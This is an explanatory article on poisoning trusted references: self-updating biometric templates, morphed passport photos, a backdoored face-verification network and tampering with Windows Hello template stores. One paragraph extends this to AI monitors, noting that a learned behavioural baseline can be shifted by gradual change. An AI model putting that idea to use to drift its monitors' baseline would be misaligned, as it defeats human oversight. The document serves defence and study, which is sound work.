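# Poisoning the trusted reference in biometric verification and AI monitoring

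## What a check against a trusted reference is, and where it can be corrupted

Many security systems decide whether to accept an input by comparing it with stored data they treat as correct. This stored data is the reference, and a test that accepts or flags an input by its similarity to a reference is a reference-anchored check. Reference poisoning means deliberately corrupting the reference so that the comparison runs as designed but gives the wrong answer. Researchers have studied it since 2012 in biometrics, the recognition of people by their bodies or habits. A phone that learns its owner's face has all the parts of a reference-anchored check.

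When someone sets up Face ID on an iPhone, a step called enrolment, the camera captures their face and a neural network turns each capture into a feature vector, a list of numbers describing the face. The phone discards the images and keeps the vectors as the owner's template. At each later unlock attempt, it computes a new vector and a matching score, which measures how closely the new vector resembles the template. The phone unlocks if the score reaches the acceptance threshold.

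The template also changes with use. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, after a successful match the phone may keep the new vector, if its quality is good enough, and use it for a limited number of further matches before discarding it. Adding accepted inputs to the reference without outside confirmation is called self-update. Apple also describes an update for larger changes, such as a shaved beard. If the face narrowly fails to match and the user immediately enters the passcode, the phone captures the face again and adds the new capture to the template. Apple's *Face ID & Privacy* (2025) lists both kinds of update as current practice. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) calls passcode-confirmed updates supervised, because something other than the face confirms the user's identity.

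### The basic matcher and its errors

The simplest matcher takes an average. If enrolment yields n feature vectors x₁ to xₙ, the template is their mean,

m = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

and the system accepts a new vector x if

‖x − m‖ ≤ r

where ‖x − m‖ is the straight-line distance between x and m. The system therefore accepts everything inside a ball of radius r around the mean. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012), in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, used this matcher in the first demonstration of poisoning against a self-updating biometric system. They rewrote the distance as a score, s = 1/(1 + ‖x − m‖), which is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the vectors move apart. On that scale an acceptance threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a radius of 1.

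The update threshold is the similarity an input must reach before it may change the template. If a designer sets this threshold at 0.8, only inputs within 0.25 of the mean can change the template, and an input at distance 0.6 unlocks the system but leaves the template as it was. Biggio and colleagues describe the update threshold as usually stricter than the unlocking threshold. Lovisotto and colleagues, writing seven years later, report that current systems generally use one threshold for both purposes, so that the template keeps up with changes in the user. In Apple's passcode route, the requirement for updating is lower than the requirement for unlocking, since a face that has just failed can still lead to a change in the template.

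Any threshold produces two kinds of error. *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* (Schulz, Funk and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definitions. The false accept rate is the share of attempts by unauthorised people that are accepted, and the false reject rate is the share of attempts by authorised people that are rejected. Suppose a device's owner makes ten attempts, at distances 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.2 from the mean. Ten strangers try once each, at distances 0.8, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.3.

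| Radius r | Strangers accepted | False accept rate | Owner's attempts rejected | False reject rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 1.0 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 1.25 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 0 of 10 | 0% |

With a larger radius, the system rejects the owner less often but admits strangers more often. At r = 1.0, both error rates are 10%. This shared value is the equal error rate, which researchers use to compare systems without having to agree on a threshold.

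Phones operate far from that point, because a false acceptance does more harm than a second try. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* puts the chance that a random person could unlock a device with Face ID at less than 1 in 1 million, though it is higher for twins, for siblings who look like the user and for children under 13. The figure rises to as much as 1 in 500,000 if the owner enrols two appearances. For the fingerprint reader, it rises from 1 in 50,000 with one enrolled finger to 1 in 10,000 with five. Each extra entry in the reference gives strangers one more chance to match by accident, so adding entries reduces security somewhat even when nobody is attacking the reference.

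The false accept rate is a poor way to detect poisoning. It is an average over many strangers, so a corrupted template that admits one particular person barely changes it. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the overall error rates of the face recognition systems they poisoned hardly changed. The damage appears in the attacker acceptance rate, the share of the attacker's own unaltered samples that the system accepts as the victim's.

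### Why systems update their references

Self-update exposes the template to interference, so the case for it depends on the drawbacks of leaving the template unchanged. A template made in one sitting describes a person under one set of conditions. Later captures differ because light, pose and expression vary, sensors add noise, and people age or change their habits. The older remedy is to re-enrol people under supervision. Orrù (2021), in *Template update algorithms and their application to face recognition systems*, calls this invasive, expensive and time-consuming, and doubts that a human supervisor could pick the most representative samples with so many kinds of variation to consider at once.

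How quickly a frozen template goes stale depends heavily on what it records, and typing rhythm is among the worst cases. Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, analysed data from 85 people who typed 40 passwords, four times each, in weekly sessions over eight weeks. They compared four matchers, from a scaled version of the distance-to-the-mean rule to a Transformer network, and let none of them update. Depending on the matcher, equal error rates ran from 14.6% to 27.2% in the week of enrolment and from 25.5% to 37.1% seven weeks later. A better matcher would not have solved the problem, because the four differed by 12.6 percentage points in starting error rate but by only 2.3 points in how much they worsened. Eight weeks is too short for bodily ageing, so the loss comes from practice, motor variation and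 changes of circumstance such as new hardware. Current designs for typing recognition therefore include adaptation. *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (2026) proposes a system that freezes its main network after training and updates only a small adapter of 512 parameters as the user changes.

Face references remain usable for much longer. Schulz and colleagues photographed volunteers repeatedly over more than two and a half years in a studio with standardised lighting. Matching scores varied more from one day to another than over the whole period. *Face Recognition Performance Under Aging* (Deb, Best-Rowden and Jain, 2017) found a significant loss of accuracy only beyond 8.5 years. Fingerprints may be even more stable. Schulz and colleagues cite a study of 15,597 people over up to twelve years in which scores declined but accuracy remained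 stable when the images were good. *Ageing Drift in Binary Face Templates* (2025) treats ageing as common to all biometric traits and discusses periodic re-enrolment as a remedy.

On these figures, ageing alone is a weak reason for a face recognition system to update its template at every unlock, since re-enrolment every few years would deal with most of it. Day-to-day variation is a better reason. Enrolment can capture some of this variation, for instance by having the user turn their head, but it can't capture later changes such as a new beard. Frequent updates are harder to avoid in a typing system, because its template loses accuracy within weeks.

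A strict update threshold, which admits only the safest samples, can keep most impostor samples out of the template, but it can also exclude most of the genuine samples the system should learn from. In *A New Protocol to Evaluate the Resistance of Template Update Systems*, Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi (2013) tested such a threshold on typing data from 51 people over eight sessions, mixing genuine attempts with attempts by impostors who did not try to imitate the victim. The strict threshold kept the inclusion rate for impostor samples at around 0.1%, but the system missed more than 84% of the genuine samples, and its error rates were only slightly better than those of a system with no updating. A looser threshold missed at most 26% of the genuine samples and cut errors much further when impostors made up half of the attempts or fewer. When they made up more than half, the share of impostor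 samples that got into the template grew from session to session.

Biggio and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with faces. They set each user's update threshold so that no impostor in their validation data would pass, and for most of their 40 users the template was then never updated. A system most needs to learn from the samples that look least like the template, but an attacker's samples also look unlike it.

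### Three points of attack

An attacker can corrupt a reference when someone creates it, while it sits in storage, or when the system updates it.

A reference can first be corrupted when it is created, and any fault introduced then affects every later comparison. Russu's doctoral thesis on the weak points of biometric systems describes enrolment as taking place in front of a human supervisor, who can at least see whose face or finger is being recorded, but a phone owner enrols alone. In both cases, the system has no earlier record to compare the new samples with, so it cannot detect a false record by comparison.

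Anyone who can write to the stored record can corrupt it. Russu lists substituting and deleting templates among the known attacks, and gives the example of an attacker who adds their own fingerprint to another client's set. An attacker who controls the channel between the database and the matcher can also send false template data at the moment of comparison, leaving the database intact.

Updates differ from both because the system itself makes the harmful change. In the traditional self-update algorithm described by Orrù, the system estimates an update threshold from the enrolled templates, adds every new sample that falls within it, and then re-estimates the threshold from the enlarged collection. An impostor's sample, once accepted, therefore affects which samples are accepted next. With the averaging matcher, each accepted sample pulls the mean towards itself, and an attacker who knows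 the update rule can work out the shortest series of inputs that moves the mean to a chosen point.

Attacking these points requires different kinds of access. An attacker who can write to the store can replace the template in one step, without having to meet the matching threshold. One who can only submit inputs has to get each of them past the check. Lovisotto and colleagues assume the weaker attacker, who can stand in front of the sensor and has one photograph of the victim, but cannot change the template directly or feed digital images into the system. They justify this by the protection that commercial products give to stored templates, such as the Secure Enclave, the isolated hardware in which Apple's devices keep theirs. Encryption and isolated hardware protect well against an attacker who writes to the store, but not against one who submits inputs, because the system will encrypt and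 guard a poisoned template just as it would a sound one.

Attackers also have different goals. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates integrity violations, which force a system to produce the results the adversary wants, from availability breakdowns, which stop other users from getting timely and reliable access. In biometrics, an integrity violation lets the attacker in, while an availability breakdown locks out the genuine user. Russu notes that when a system keeps several templates per person, an attacker can get in by planting just one, but has to spoil most of the victim's templates to lock the victim out.

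When the template is a single mean, the two effects tend to occur together, because moving the mean towards the attacker moves it away from the owner. This is a problem for an attacker who wants lasting access because, as Lovisotto and colleagues point out, a victim whose phone stops recognising them will enrol again and wipe out the poison. Their attacker therefore tries to be accepted alongside the owner. The attacker also tries to cause few rejections during the poisoning, since five failed attempts on an Apple device bring up the passcode screen.

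### Poisoning and evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input and leaves the reference intact, for example by pressing a fake fingerprint onto a sensor. In the notation of the basic matcher, the attacker looks for a disguised x that satisfies ‖x − m‖ ≤ r for a fixed m. In a poisoning attack, the attacker moves m until their own undisguised x satisfies the same inequality. Evasion has to succeed at every entry, whereas a poisoned template keeps admitting the attacker until someone replaces it or later updates reverse the shift.

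NIST places poisoning in the training stage of a machine learning system and evasion in the deployment stage. These stages overlap when a reference updates itself, because any accepted input may also become training data. Poisoning through updates begins with evasion. In the attack Biggio and colleagues describe, the attacker prints a series of fake faces on paper, and each must pass the check before it can shift the template.

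Lovisotto and colleagues raise an objection to the earlier work. If the attacker can get arbitrary printed or digital faces past the liveness test, which checks whether a real person is in front of the camera, then a picture of the victim would open the system at any time and poisoning is unnecessary. The objection is fair for a system that paper photographs can fool. Poisoning still makes sense for someone who can reach the device only a few times, has limited means of disguise, and wants to open it later using only their own face.

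Checks on AI systems rely on similar references. Some detectors learn what acceptable data looks like from a clean set, a small collection of examples that their builders assume to be trustworthy. A bad example in that set distorts the detector from the start. Other checks compare a model's output with an answer key or with the output of a reference model believed to be sound, and they are only as reliable as the stored key or model. Monitors with a learned baseline flag departures from an AI system's normal behaviour. If the baseline keeps absorbing new behaviour, a gradual change can shift it, much as accepted captures shift a face template.

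## False records made at enrolment

The face image on an electronic passport's chip serves as a reference. At an automated border gate, a camera photographs the traveller and a matcher compares the new image with the one on the chip. Where applicants supply their own photographs, the person with most to gain from a false record also provides the image for it, and needs no access to any database.

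The best-studied attack of this kind is face morphing, which blends photographs of two people into one image that resembles both. Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni (2014) introduced it in *The Magic Passport* with the story of a wanted criminal who can't fly abroad on his own passport. A friend applies for a passport with a photograph blended from both their faces. The official sees a picture that looks like the applicant and issues the document, and the criminal travels on it. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, NIST's guide for passport offices and border agencies, call the result a "fraudulently obtained genuine" document. The passport is authentic, so a check for forgery finds nothing wrong.

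Police encountered morphed photographs before researchers described the technique. According to Biometric Update's *Germany to mandate biometric photos for documents*, Germany's federal police found their first case in 2013, when a traveller presented a British e-passport whose photograph combined the traveller's features with the owner's. Nobody knows how common morphs are. Ngan and Grother note that their prevalence is hard to measure without technical means of detection, and that the known cases were found through ordinary border and immigration work.

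### Why one photograph matches two people

Under the distance rule ‖x − m‖ ≤ r, a reference that lies between two people can be close enough to both. Let a and b be the feature vectors of the criminal and the accomplice, d the distance between them, and w the criminal's share of the blend. If the matcher's network placed the blended face on the straight line between the two, the reference would be

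m = w·a + (1 − w)·b

and the two people's distances from it would be

‖a − m‖ = (1 − w)·d and ‖b − m‖ = w·d

With an even blend, both distances are d/2, so the gate admits both people whenever d ≤ 2r. If r = 1 and d = 1.6, the two people are too far apart to pass as each other, but each is only 0.8 from the blend. In practice the pair has to be closer than 2r, because real networks don't place blended faces exactly on the line and every live capture adds some deviation.

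The blend need not be even. A smaller share of the criminal makes the photograph look more like the accomplice, who has to face the official at the counter, but it also moves the reference away from the criminal. Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing* reports one expert's observation that 30% of another person's features can be enough for a match. At w = 0.3, the two people must lie within about 1.43r of each other, so the choice of accomplice matters a good deal. Ngan and Grother expect more trouble from pairs of the same sex with similar age and race, and the most from siblings and twins.

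Older morphing software marks matching points on the two faces, warps both to a shared shape and averages the colours. This can leave ghosted edges or odd skin texture, especially around the eyes, nostrils and lips. Newer methods generate the blended face with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many AI image generators. *StableMorph* (Kabbani, Raja and colleagues, 2025) reports diffusion morphs that match or exceed genuine photographs in image quality and still fool face recognition. Detectors and officials trained to look for blending faults will find fewer of them in such images.

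### How often morphs get through

Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026), in *Printed and Scanned*, tested 5,483 morphs from six morphing methods against four openly available face matchers. They set each matcher's threshold to accept one stranger in a thousand. At that setting, the matchers accepted between 71% and 99% of the morphs, depending on the matcher and the morphing method. The researchers then printed every image and scanned it back in, as some passport offices do with paper photographs. After scanning at 600 dots per inch, the matchers accepted between 81% and more than 99% of the morphs. The researchers suggest that printing smooths away fine blending faults while keeping the coarser facial structure that matchers rely on.

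These rates depend on the threshold, which Paulo and colleagues took from a standard collection of face photographs rather than from border data. The choice of data can affect the threshold, as Apila (2026) shows in *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition*. For the same matcher and a false accept rate of 0.1%, two collections of computer-generated faces gave similarity thresholds of 0.492 and 0.640. Setting the threshold too high turns away genuine travellers, while setting it too low lets in more morphs, because a morph generally resembles the traveller less than a true photograph does. At the strictest setting Apila tried, the threshold from one collection rejected 0.2% of genuine comparisons on a set of real portraits, and the threshold from the other rejected 5.9%.

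Apila is concerned about the Entry/Exit System, the European Union's new database of the faces and fingerprints of travellers from outside the Union. EU rules set accuracy targets for the central system but don't specify how member states should choose their local thresholds. Border guards are supposed to compare each traveller with their passport photograph before enrolling them. A criminal who passed that comparison with a morphed passport photograph would have their own face and fingerprints recorded under the accomplice's name, so the false reference in the passport would lead to another in the database. The new record would at least match only the criminal, so the accomplice would fail a fingerprint check against it.

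Better matchers have not solved the problem. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* summarises results for leading commercial developers that Mei Ngan of NIST presented in May 2026. Over seven years, their products had become much better at recognising genuine users, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little if at all. One likely reason is that a matcher has to tolerate differences in age, pose and lighting, and a morph can fall within the same tolerance. NIST hopes that work on telling twins apart will help, since a matcher that separates twins must rely on finer differences.

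At the same workshop, Annalisa Franco, one of the three researchers behind the 2014 paper, was slightly more hopeful. Her early results suggest that recognition systems are becoming more resistant to morphs, though the attacks are improving too. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* describes her use of Morphing Attack Potential, a new international measure that counts how many capture attempts a morph passes and on how many different matchers. The measure distinguishes a morph that succeeds once on one system from one that would work at almost any gate, which is far more useful to a criminal who can't choose the equipment.

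Human officers can't be relied on to catch morphs. David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde told the workshop that untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of equal blends of two faces as matches for the fraudster. Teaching people what morphs are improved their performance by only 10 percent, and other studies found no advantage from professional experience. Robertson recommends choosing officers who are naturally good at recognising unfamiliar faces.

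### How well software detects morphs

NIST has tested morph detectors since 2018. Developers submit software, and NIST runs it on images the developers have never seen. The images range from crude blends made with free tools to high-quality ones with almost no visible trace of manipulation. NIST measures the share of morphs each detector misses and the share of genuine photographs it wrongly flags. The newest edition of NIST's *FATE MORPH*, from January 2026, compares miss rates when detectors are set to wrongly flag 0.3% of genuine photographs.

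Morph detectors need a low false alarm rate because almost all applications are honest. Suppose a passport office receives 10,000 photographs a day and one of them is a morph. A detector that catches 72% of morphs and wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs would produce about 100 false alarms a day and find the morph on roughly seven days in ten. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.3% would reduce the false alarms to about 30 a day, but the detector would also miss more morphs. Ngan and Grother advise agencies to set the threshold partly by how many flagged photographs their staff can investigate.

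Some detectors look for traces of the blending process in a single image, so a passport office can use them before anyone has a second photograph of the applicant. Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) found in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* that these detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs. By August 2025, according to NIST, the best caught up to 100% at the same false alarm rate, provided they had trained on examples from the software that made the morph. On morphs from unfamiliar software, accuracy could fall well below 40%. An attacker can choose the software, so the lower figure is the better guide to security.

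Printing and scanning also makes morphs harder to detect. Paulo and colleagues tested eight single-image detectors, all trained only on digital images, before and after this step. The average equal error rate rose from 11% to about 42%, where 50% is no better than guessing. The rate for one detector, which the same three researchers had built, rose from 5% to 78%. An equal error rate above 50% means that the detector tends to score morphs as more genuine than real photographs. This detector relies on fine spatial patterns in the image, which printing replaces with a pattern of ink dots. The most robust of the eight was trained on simulated blending faults instead of the output of particular morphing programs, and its error rate rose only from 1% to about 7%.

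Retraining on printed images would probably recover some of the loss, and the experiment used only one printer. Still, an agency can't assume that printing will cause only false alarms. In NIST's 2020 test, most detectors flagged genuine printed photographs as morphs, which takes up staff time but lets few morphs through. The worst detector in Paulo and colleagues' experiment missed the morphs instead.

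Other detectors compare the suspect photograph with a second one known to be genuine, such as a live capture at the gate. They generalise better because most use face recognition to check whether the two images show the same person, so they rely less on the traces left by any particular morphing program. NIST reported in 2025 that the best caught between 72% and 90% of morphs, depending on the morphing software. In May 2026 Ngan said a leading detector of this type caught roughly 72% while wrongly flagging one genuine photograph in a hundred. She suggested running such detectors behind the scenes first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

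When an authority enrols someone for the first time, it has no second photograph to compare with the one submitted. At renewal it may have earlier photographs of the applicant, but these help only if they are genuine. If the earlier passport already carried a morph of the same two people, the new morph will match it very well. An authority can also search its whole database for faces like the one submitted. According to Ngan and Grother, a search with a genuine renewal photograph should return the applicant's own earlier photographs with very high scores, while a search with a morph tends to return somewhat lower scores and may bring up two different people.

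Even with a trusted live photograph, the evidence is ambiguous. A morph typically scores lower against the traveller than a genuine photograph of them would, but higher than a stranger's photograph. Ageing, injury, surgery and poor image quality can also produce a score in this range. Ngan and Grother therefore recommend taking a second, high-quality live photograph and inspecting scars, moles and ears by eye before an officer draws any conclusion. If the passport also stores fingerprints or iris images, the officer can check those too. They are much harder to blend in advance because authorities often collect them in person.

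### Taking the photograph under official control

Detecting altered photographs would matter less if applicants could not submit them. Ngan and Grother call keeping morphs out of the system one of the most effective defences, and they most trust a live photograph taken in front of a trained attendant. The attendant can see who is being photographed, and the applicant never handles the image before it reaches the authority.

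Germany has required a version of this for passports, identity cards and electronic residence permits since 1 May 2025. The German government's *Effectively preventing manipulation* explains that applicants may no longer bring their own photographs. Either a member of staff supervises the capture at the issuing office, or a private studio takes the picture and sends it to the authority over a secure channel. The German interior ministry's leaflet for photographers, *Neue Regelungen ab Mai 2025 für Fotodienstleistende zur Lichtbildaufnahme für Ausweisdokument* (2025), explains that the photographer uploads an encrypted image to a certified cloud service and gives the customer a printed code, which the authority uses to download the image.

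Many EU states, including Estonia, already take the photograph at the authority, as an EU regulation recommends, according to a leaflet from the municipality of Hamm (Sieg). Ireland instead kept online passport renewal but introduced coded photographs with encryption, according to Biometric Update's *Germany bans passport photo morphing to prevent biometric spoofs at border checks*.

The German rule stops applicants from handing over a printed morph, which was the simplest route. It also removes the print-and-scan step that badly weakens detectors. A dishonest photo studio could still upload a morph, because encryption protects an image only after upload. Fraunhofer IGD's *Digital Passport Photos Offer Better Protection* also treats morphing as a continuing risk under the new rule, though the institute develops software to detect it. Passports issued before the rule stay in use until they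 expire, so any morphs in them will reach border gates for years.

It is hard to establish how much fraud the rule has prevented, because nobody measured how many morphs German offices were receiving before it took effect. A year later, in *Auswirkungen der verpflichtenden Nutzung von elektronischen Lichtbildern im Passwesen und dem PointID-System*, Benner, von Notz and colleagues (2026) asked the government in parliament about data security, ease of use and the effect on local businesses. So far, the case for supervised capture is that it closes a route for submitting morphs, and no measured fall in fraud supports it.

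Photo booths are a compromise between supervision and convenience. Ngan and Grother accept a booth that sends its pictures straight to the authority and protects them cryptographically, but they trust it less than a staffed counter. They also require presentation attack detection, which tests for a printed picture, a screen or a mask in front of the camera. Otherwise someone could show the booth a morph on a tablet.

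In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) demonstrate a different weakness of unattended capture. They used a sheet of glass, which an attendant would probably notice, to reflect one face over another so that the two blended before the light reached the camera. The blended images fooled face matchers and passed tests for morphs and presentation attacks, at rates that varied by model. The experiment used 100 faces displayed on a laptop screen, with no living subjects and no depth-sensing camera, so the attack remains untested against a real booth.

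### Enrolling from home

In remote enrolment, no official controls the camera or the room. An applicant uses their own phone to photograph an identity document and record their face, and the service compares the two. Ngan and Grother note that an attacker can put a morph on a fake document and still pass the comparison. If the service then stores the face as the reference for logins, every later check will confirm the false identity.

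The attacker can hold a printed or displayed image up to the camera, or can carry out an injection attack, which bypasses the camera and feeds the service a prepared image or a synthetic video. A liveness test may ask the person to move or blink, but a good enough synthetic video can show a face doing both. The service therefore also needs evidence that the images came from a real camera on an unmodified device, which it can't get by examining the face alone.

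Ngan and Grother count dedicated phone and tablet apps as an acceptable form of trusted capture if the apps defend against both kinds of attack, though again at a lower level of trust than attended enrolment. They also suggest sending suspicious cases to a staffed office. A service can then set its detector to flag aggressively, because a genuine applicant flagged by mistake loses time but can still enrol. This works only if applicants can reach an office, and most of the burden of false alarms falls on people who live far from one.

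### When the matcher is corrupt and the record is sound

An attacker can get a similar result by corrupting the network that compares faces, without changing anyone's reference. In *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) trained a network to decide whether two photographs show the same person. In a small share of the training pairs, they replaced one photograph with a picture of the attacker and labelled the pair as a match. The trained network judged other faces normally but accepted the attacker as a match for anyone.

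The attack had a high success rate on people whose faces were not in the training data, even when only 1% of the training pairs were poisoned. It therefore works against users who enrol after the attacker has finished. But the attacker needs full control of training, which Guo and colleagues consider realistic when a company buys its face matcher from an outside provider.

This backdoor lets one person into every account on the system, while a morph lets two people use the same document. A passport office can fix a morph by cancelling the passport and taking a new photograph under supervision. With a backdoored matcher, every stored face is genuine, so inspecting the records finds nothing wrong. The attacker would keep access until the operator replaced the network, even if all the users enrolled again.

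## Tampering with stored references

An attacker can corrupt stored records that were sound at enrolment, as is well documented for Windows Hello for Business, Microsoft's sign-in system for company computers. The system encrypts its face templates and checks them for changes, but neither measure stops someone with administrator rights.

Windows Hello for Business lets employees sign in with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN instead of a password. *Windows Hello for Business*, a 2025 series of posts by the German security firm ERNW, describes how face sign-in works. A Windows service compares the camera image with the templates of the people enrolled on the computer. If one matches, the service returns that user's account identifier and a ticket, which unlocks the user's private key. The TPM (Trusted Platform Module), a security chip or an equivalent program inside the processor, protects this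 key and uses it to sign a message to the company's server. The server checks the signature and logs the user in.

The server never receives the face or the template, so it can't check whether the right person's face released the key. ERNW describes recognising a user and authenticating them as loosely coupled. A password takes part in the cryptography, whereas a face only unlocks a key that is already on the computer.

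### How Windows protects the templates

The template database has three parts. An encrypted header contains the key that decrypts the templates and a hash of the rest of the file. A hash is a short value computed from data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes it. A second header, which Windows leaves unencrypted, holds version and management information. The third part is a set of records, each pairing an encrypted template with a user's identifier.

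If B is the part of the file that the hash covers, the encrypted header stores

h = H(B)

and the file passes the integrity check if H(B) still equals h. This detects accidental damage. It also stops an attacker who can write to the file but can't open the header, because they can change B but can't change h to match. But computing H requires no secret. An attacker who can open the header can replace B with B′, compute H(B′) and store that value instead, and the check will pass.

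An administrator can open the header by following the same steps as the biometric service. When Windows encrypts data for an ordinary user, it derives the key from the user's password. The biometric service can't rely on a user's password, because it has to open the templates before it knows who is at the computer and before anyone has typed anything. It runs under a built-in system account, and the machine stores everything needed to derive that account's key. The design lacks what ERNW calls outside entropy, a secret that the computer doesn't already hold.

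A digital signature from a company server would be harder to forge than a local hash, because the signing key would never be on the laptop. An administrator could still tamper with the program that checks the signature, unless something outside their control protected that program.

### Exchanging and planting identities

ERNW studied the system for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) as part of a project called "Windows Dissected", which started in 2024 (David and Oßwald, 2025). David and Oßwald, who presented the work, built two demonstrations that both require administrator rights on the target computer.

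In the first, two people had enrolled their faces on one machine: a domain user, whose account is valid across the company network, and a local administrator, whose rights cover only that computer. The researchers swapped the identifiers in the two records and updated the hash. Each person's face then unlocked the other's account. Both templates were still genuine, since the attack changed only which account each one belonged to.

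The researchers later extended their tools to change the templates themselves. In the version that ERNW described after the 2025 Black Hat security conference, the attacker enrols their own face on any Windows computer, extracts the template and puts it in the victim's record on the target machine. The attacker can then sign in to the company network as the victim. Each database has its own encryption key, but the attacker can use a decrypted template on another computer.

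The victim may notice either attack, because their face opens somebody else's account after an exchange and is probably rejected after a replacement. Enrolling again after a replacement would remove the planted template.

ERNW reported the problem to Microsoft but did not expect a fix, because the attack has several prerequisites, Microsoft had left similar problems unresolved, and an optional mode called Enhanced Sign-in Security (ESS) already mitigates it. The main argument for not changing the design is that an attacker with administrator rights already controls the computer. Earlier research partly supports this. According to ERNW, Dirk-jan Mollema and Ceri Coburn showed in 2024 that a local administrator could decrypt the data protecting any enrolled user's sign-in certificate and authenticate as that user. Securing only the templates would not have prevented this.

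The argument is weaker for a company network. Local administrator rights cover one computer, while a colleague's account may give access to email, shared files and other machines. A company that lets an employee administer a laptop has not agreed to let them impersonate the laptop's other users.

### What the German study tested

BSI published ERNW's full 169-page study in July 2026. According to SC Media's *German government report details Windows Hello for Business biometric security limitations* (2026), the researchers examined Windows 10 Enterprise LTSC 2021, a business edition with long-term support, and focused on face recognition. The results apply to Windows 11 only where Microsoft has kept the same design.

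The weaknesses in template storage apply when ESS is off. BSI recommends switching it on, according to Fame Systems' summary, *Windows Hello Under the Microscope* (2026). Neither that summary nor SC Media's mentions an attack on ESS, so BSI's study is good evidence against the standard design, but its recommendation of ESS is not a test result.

The researchers also enrolled a facial mask and then signed in with it. When people enrolled wearing scarves or glasses, the system sometimes accepted somebody else in their place. Isolating the template store would not correct these errors.

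BSI advises companies to register only one Windows Hello user per device. This prevents an employee who administers their own laptop from taking over a colleague's record, because the laptop doesn't hold one. It gives less protection to someone whose laptop another person administers, because that administrator can plant a template from any computer and doesn't need to be enrolled on the victim's machine.

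BSI also concludes that a sufficiently long PIN can be safer than face recognition without ESS, because a PIN supplies the outside secret that a face does not. Belfiore (2026), in *Le gouvernement allemand a fait du reverse engineering sur Windows Hello*, calls this finding unexpected. Fame Systems notes that the ranking assumes an attacker with local administrator rights. Windows Hello for Business remains effective against phishing and stolen passwords with either method.

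### Isolating the templates and the matcher

ESS separates the templates from the parts of Windows that an administrator controls. A hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system, reserves memory that the rest of Windows can't read or change. According to Microsoft's *Windows Hello Enhanced Sign-in Security*, face matching runs in this memory, and only code there can reach the keys to the templates. For fingerprints, ESS requires readers that match prints on the sensor itself.

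The connection to the sensor also needs protection against injection attacks. In *Researchers crack Windows Hello fingerprint authentication*, Sims describes earlier attacks on several popular laptops. In each case, the main flaw was in the communication between the fingerprint reader and the rest of the system. According to Microsoft, ESS also secures this channel.

Biometric Update reports that ESS blocks the planted-template attack by default. To bypass it, an attacker would need a flaw in the hypervisor, the sensor or the protected code, which is much harder to get than administrator rights.

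But many computers can't run ESS. The PC maker has to configure it during manufacture. When Microsoft launched its Copilot+ PCs in 2024, Thurrott's *Need to Know* reported that few makers had done so, because of the cost and difficulty. Oßwald has said that PCs without Intel chips may lack a secure camera sensor. BSI's study still found very few sensors with full support.

Anyone who wanted to sign in with an external fingerprint reader generally had to switch ESS off, according to Neowin's *Here's how hackers can trick Windows Hello into thinking it's you*. Huculak (2026), in *Not sure whether to use Windows Hello or Enhanced Sign‑in Security*, reports that a Windows 11 update has extended ESS to these readers. This should help companies whose desktop computers have no built-in reader, provided they buy external ones that support ESS.

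### Why a TPM adds little

ERNW disagrees with Biometric Update, which lists storing the templates in the TPM as a possible remedy. This looks cheaper because most business PCs already have a TPM, but a TPM has little permanent memory, and the amount varies by manufacturer. It would be more practical to leave the templates on the disk and encrypt them with a key that the TPM protects. However, the biometric service would still have to obtain the templates without any secret from the user, so an administrator could obtain them the same way.

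A TPM can also withhold a key unless the computer has started with approved firmware and an approved bootloader. This helps against someone who starts the machine with different software, but it does little against an administrator working inside a normal copy of Windows, because that computer has started with the approved software.

A PIN avoids the difficulty because the user enters it each time it is needed. The TPM can require the PIN before using the key, and can limit the number of guesses. Microsoft is also giving the PIN a larger role at start-up. According to *Expand passwordless access with confidence*, published in November 2026, users will sign in with their PIN after a restart, and can use their face or fingerprint for later unlocks. Microsoft says it will build further security on this pattern. For example, the PIN could release the template key, so that a switched-off computer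 would not hold everything needed to open the database. An administrator active after the user entered the PIN might still find the key in memory.

### Deriving the key from the biometric

The only real solution ERNW sees within the existing approach is to use the biometric itself as the outside secret. Researchers call such designs biometric cryptosystems. They are difficult to build because a cryptographic key has to be exactly right every time, while two scans of the same face always differ slightly.

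Error-correcting codes can avoid this problem. Suppose a system has to protect one bit of a key, with the value 1. It repeats the bit five times to get 11111, combines this with five bits from the enrolled face using exclusive or, and stores only the result. Exclusive or gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ, so if the face bits are 10110, the system stores 01001.

At the next sign-in, the camera might produce 10010, with one bit changed. Combining this with the stored 01001 gives 11011. Most of these bits are 1, so the system recovers the correct key bit, 1. A stranger whose face gave 01100 would get 00101, which is mostly 0s, so the system would recover 0. A real key has many bits, and a stranger would have to get all of them right.

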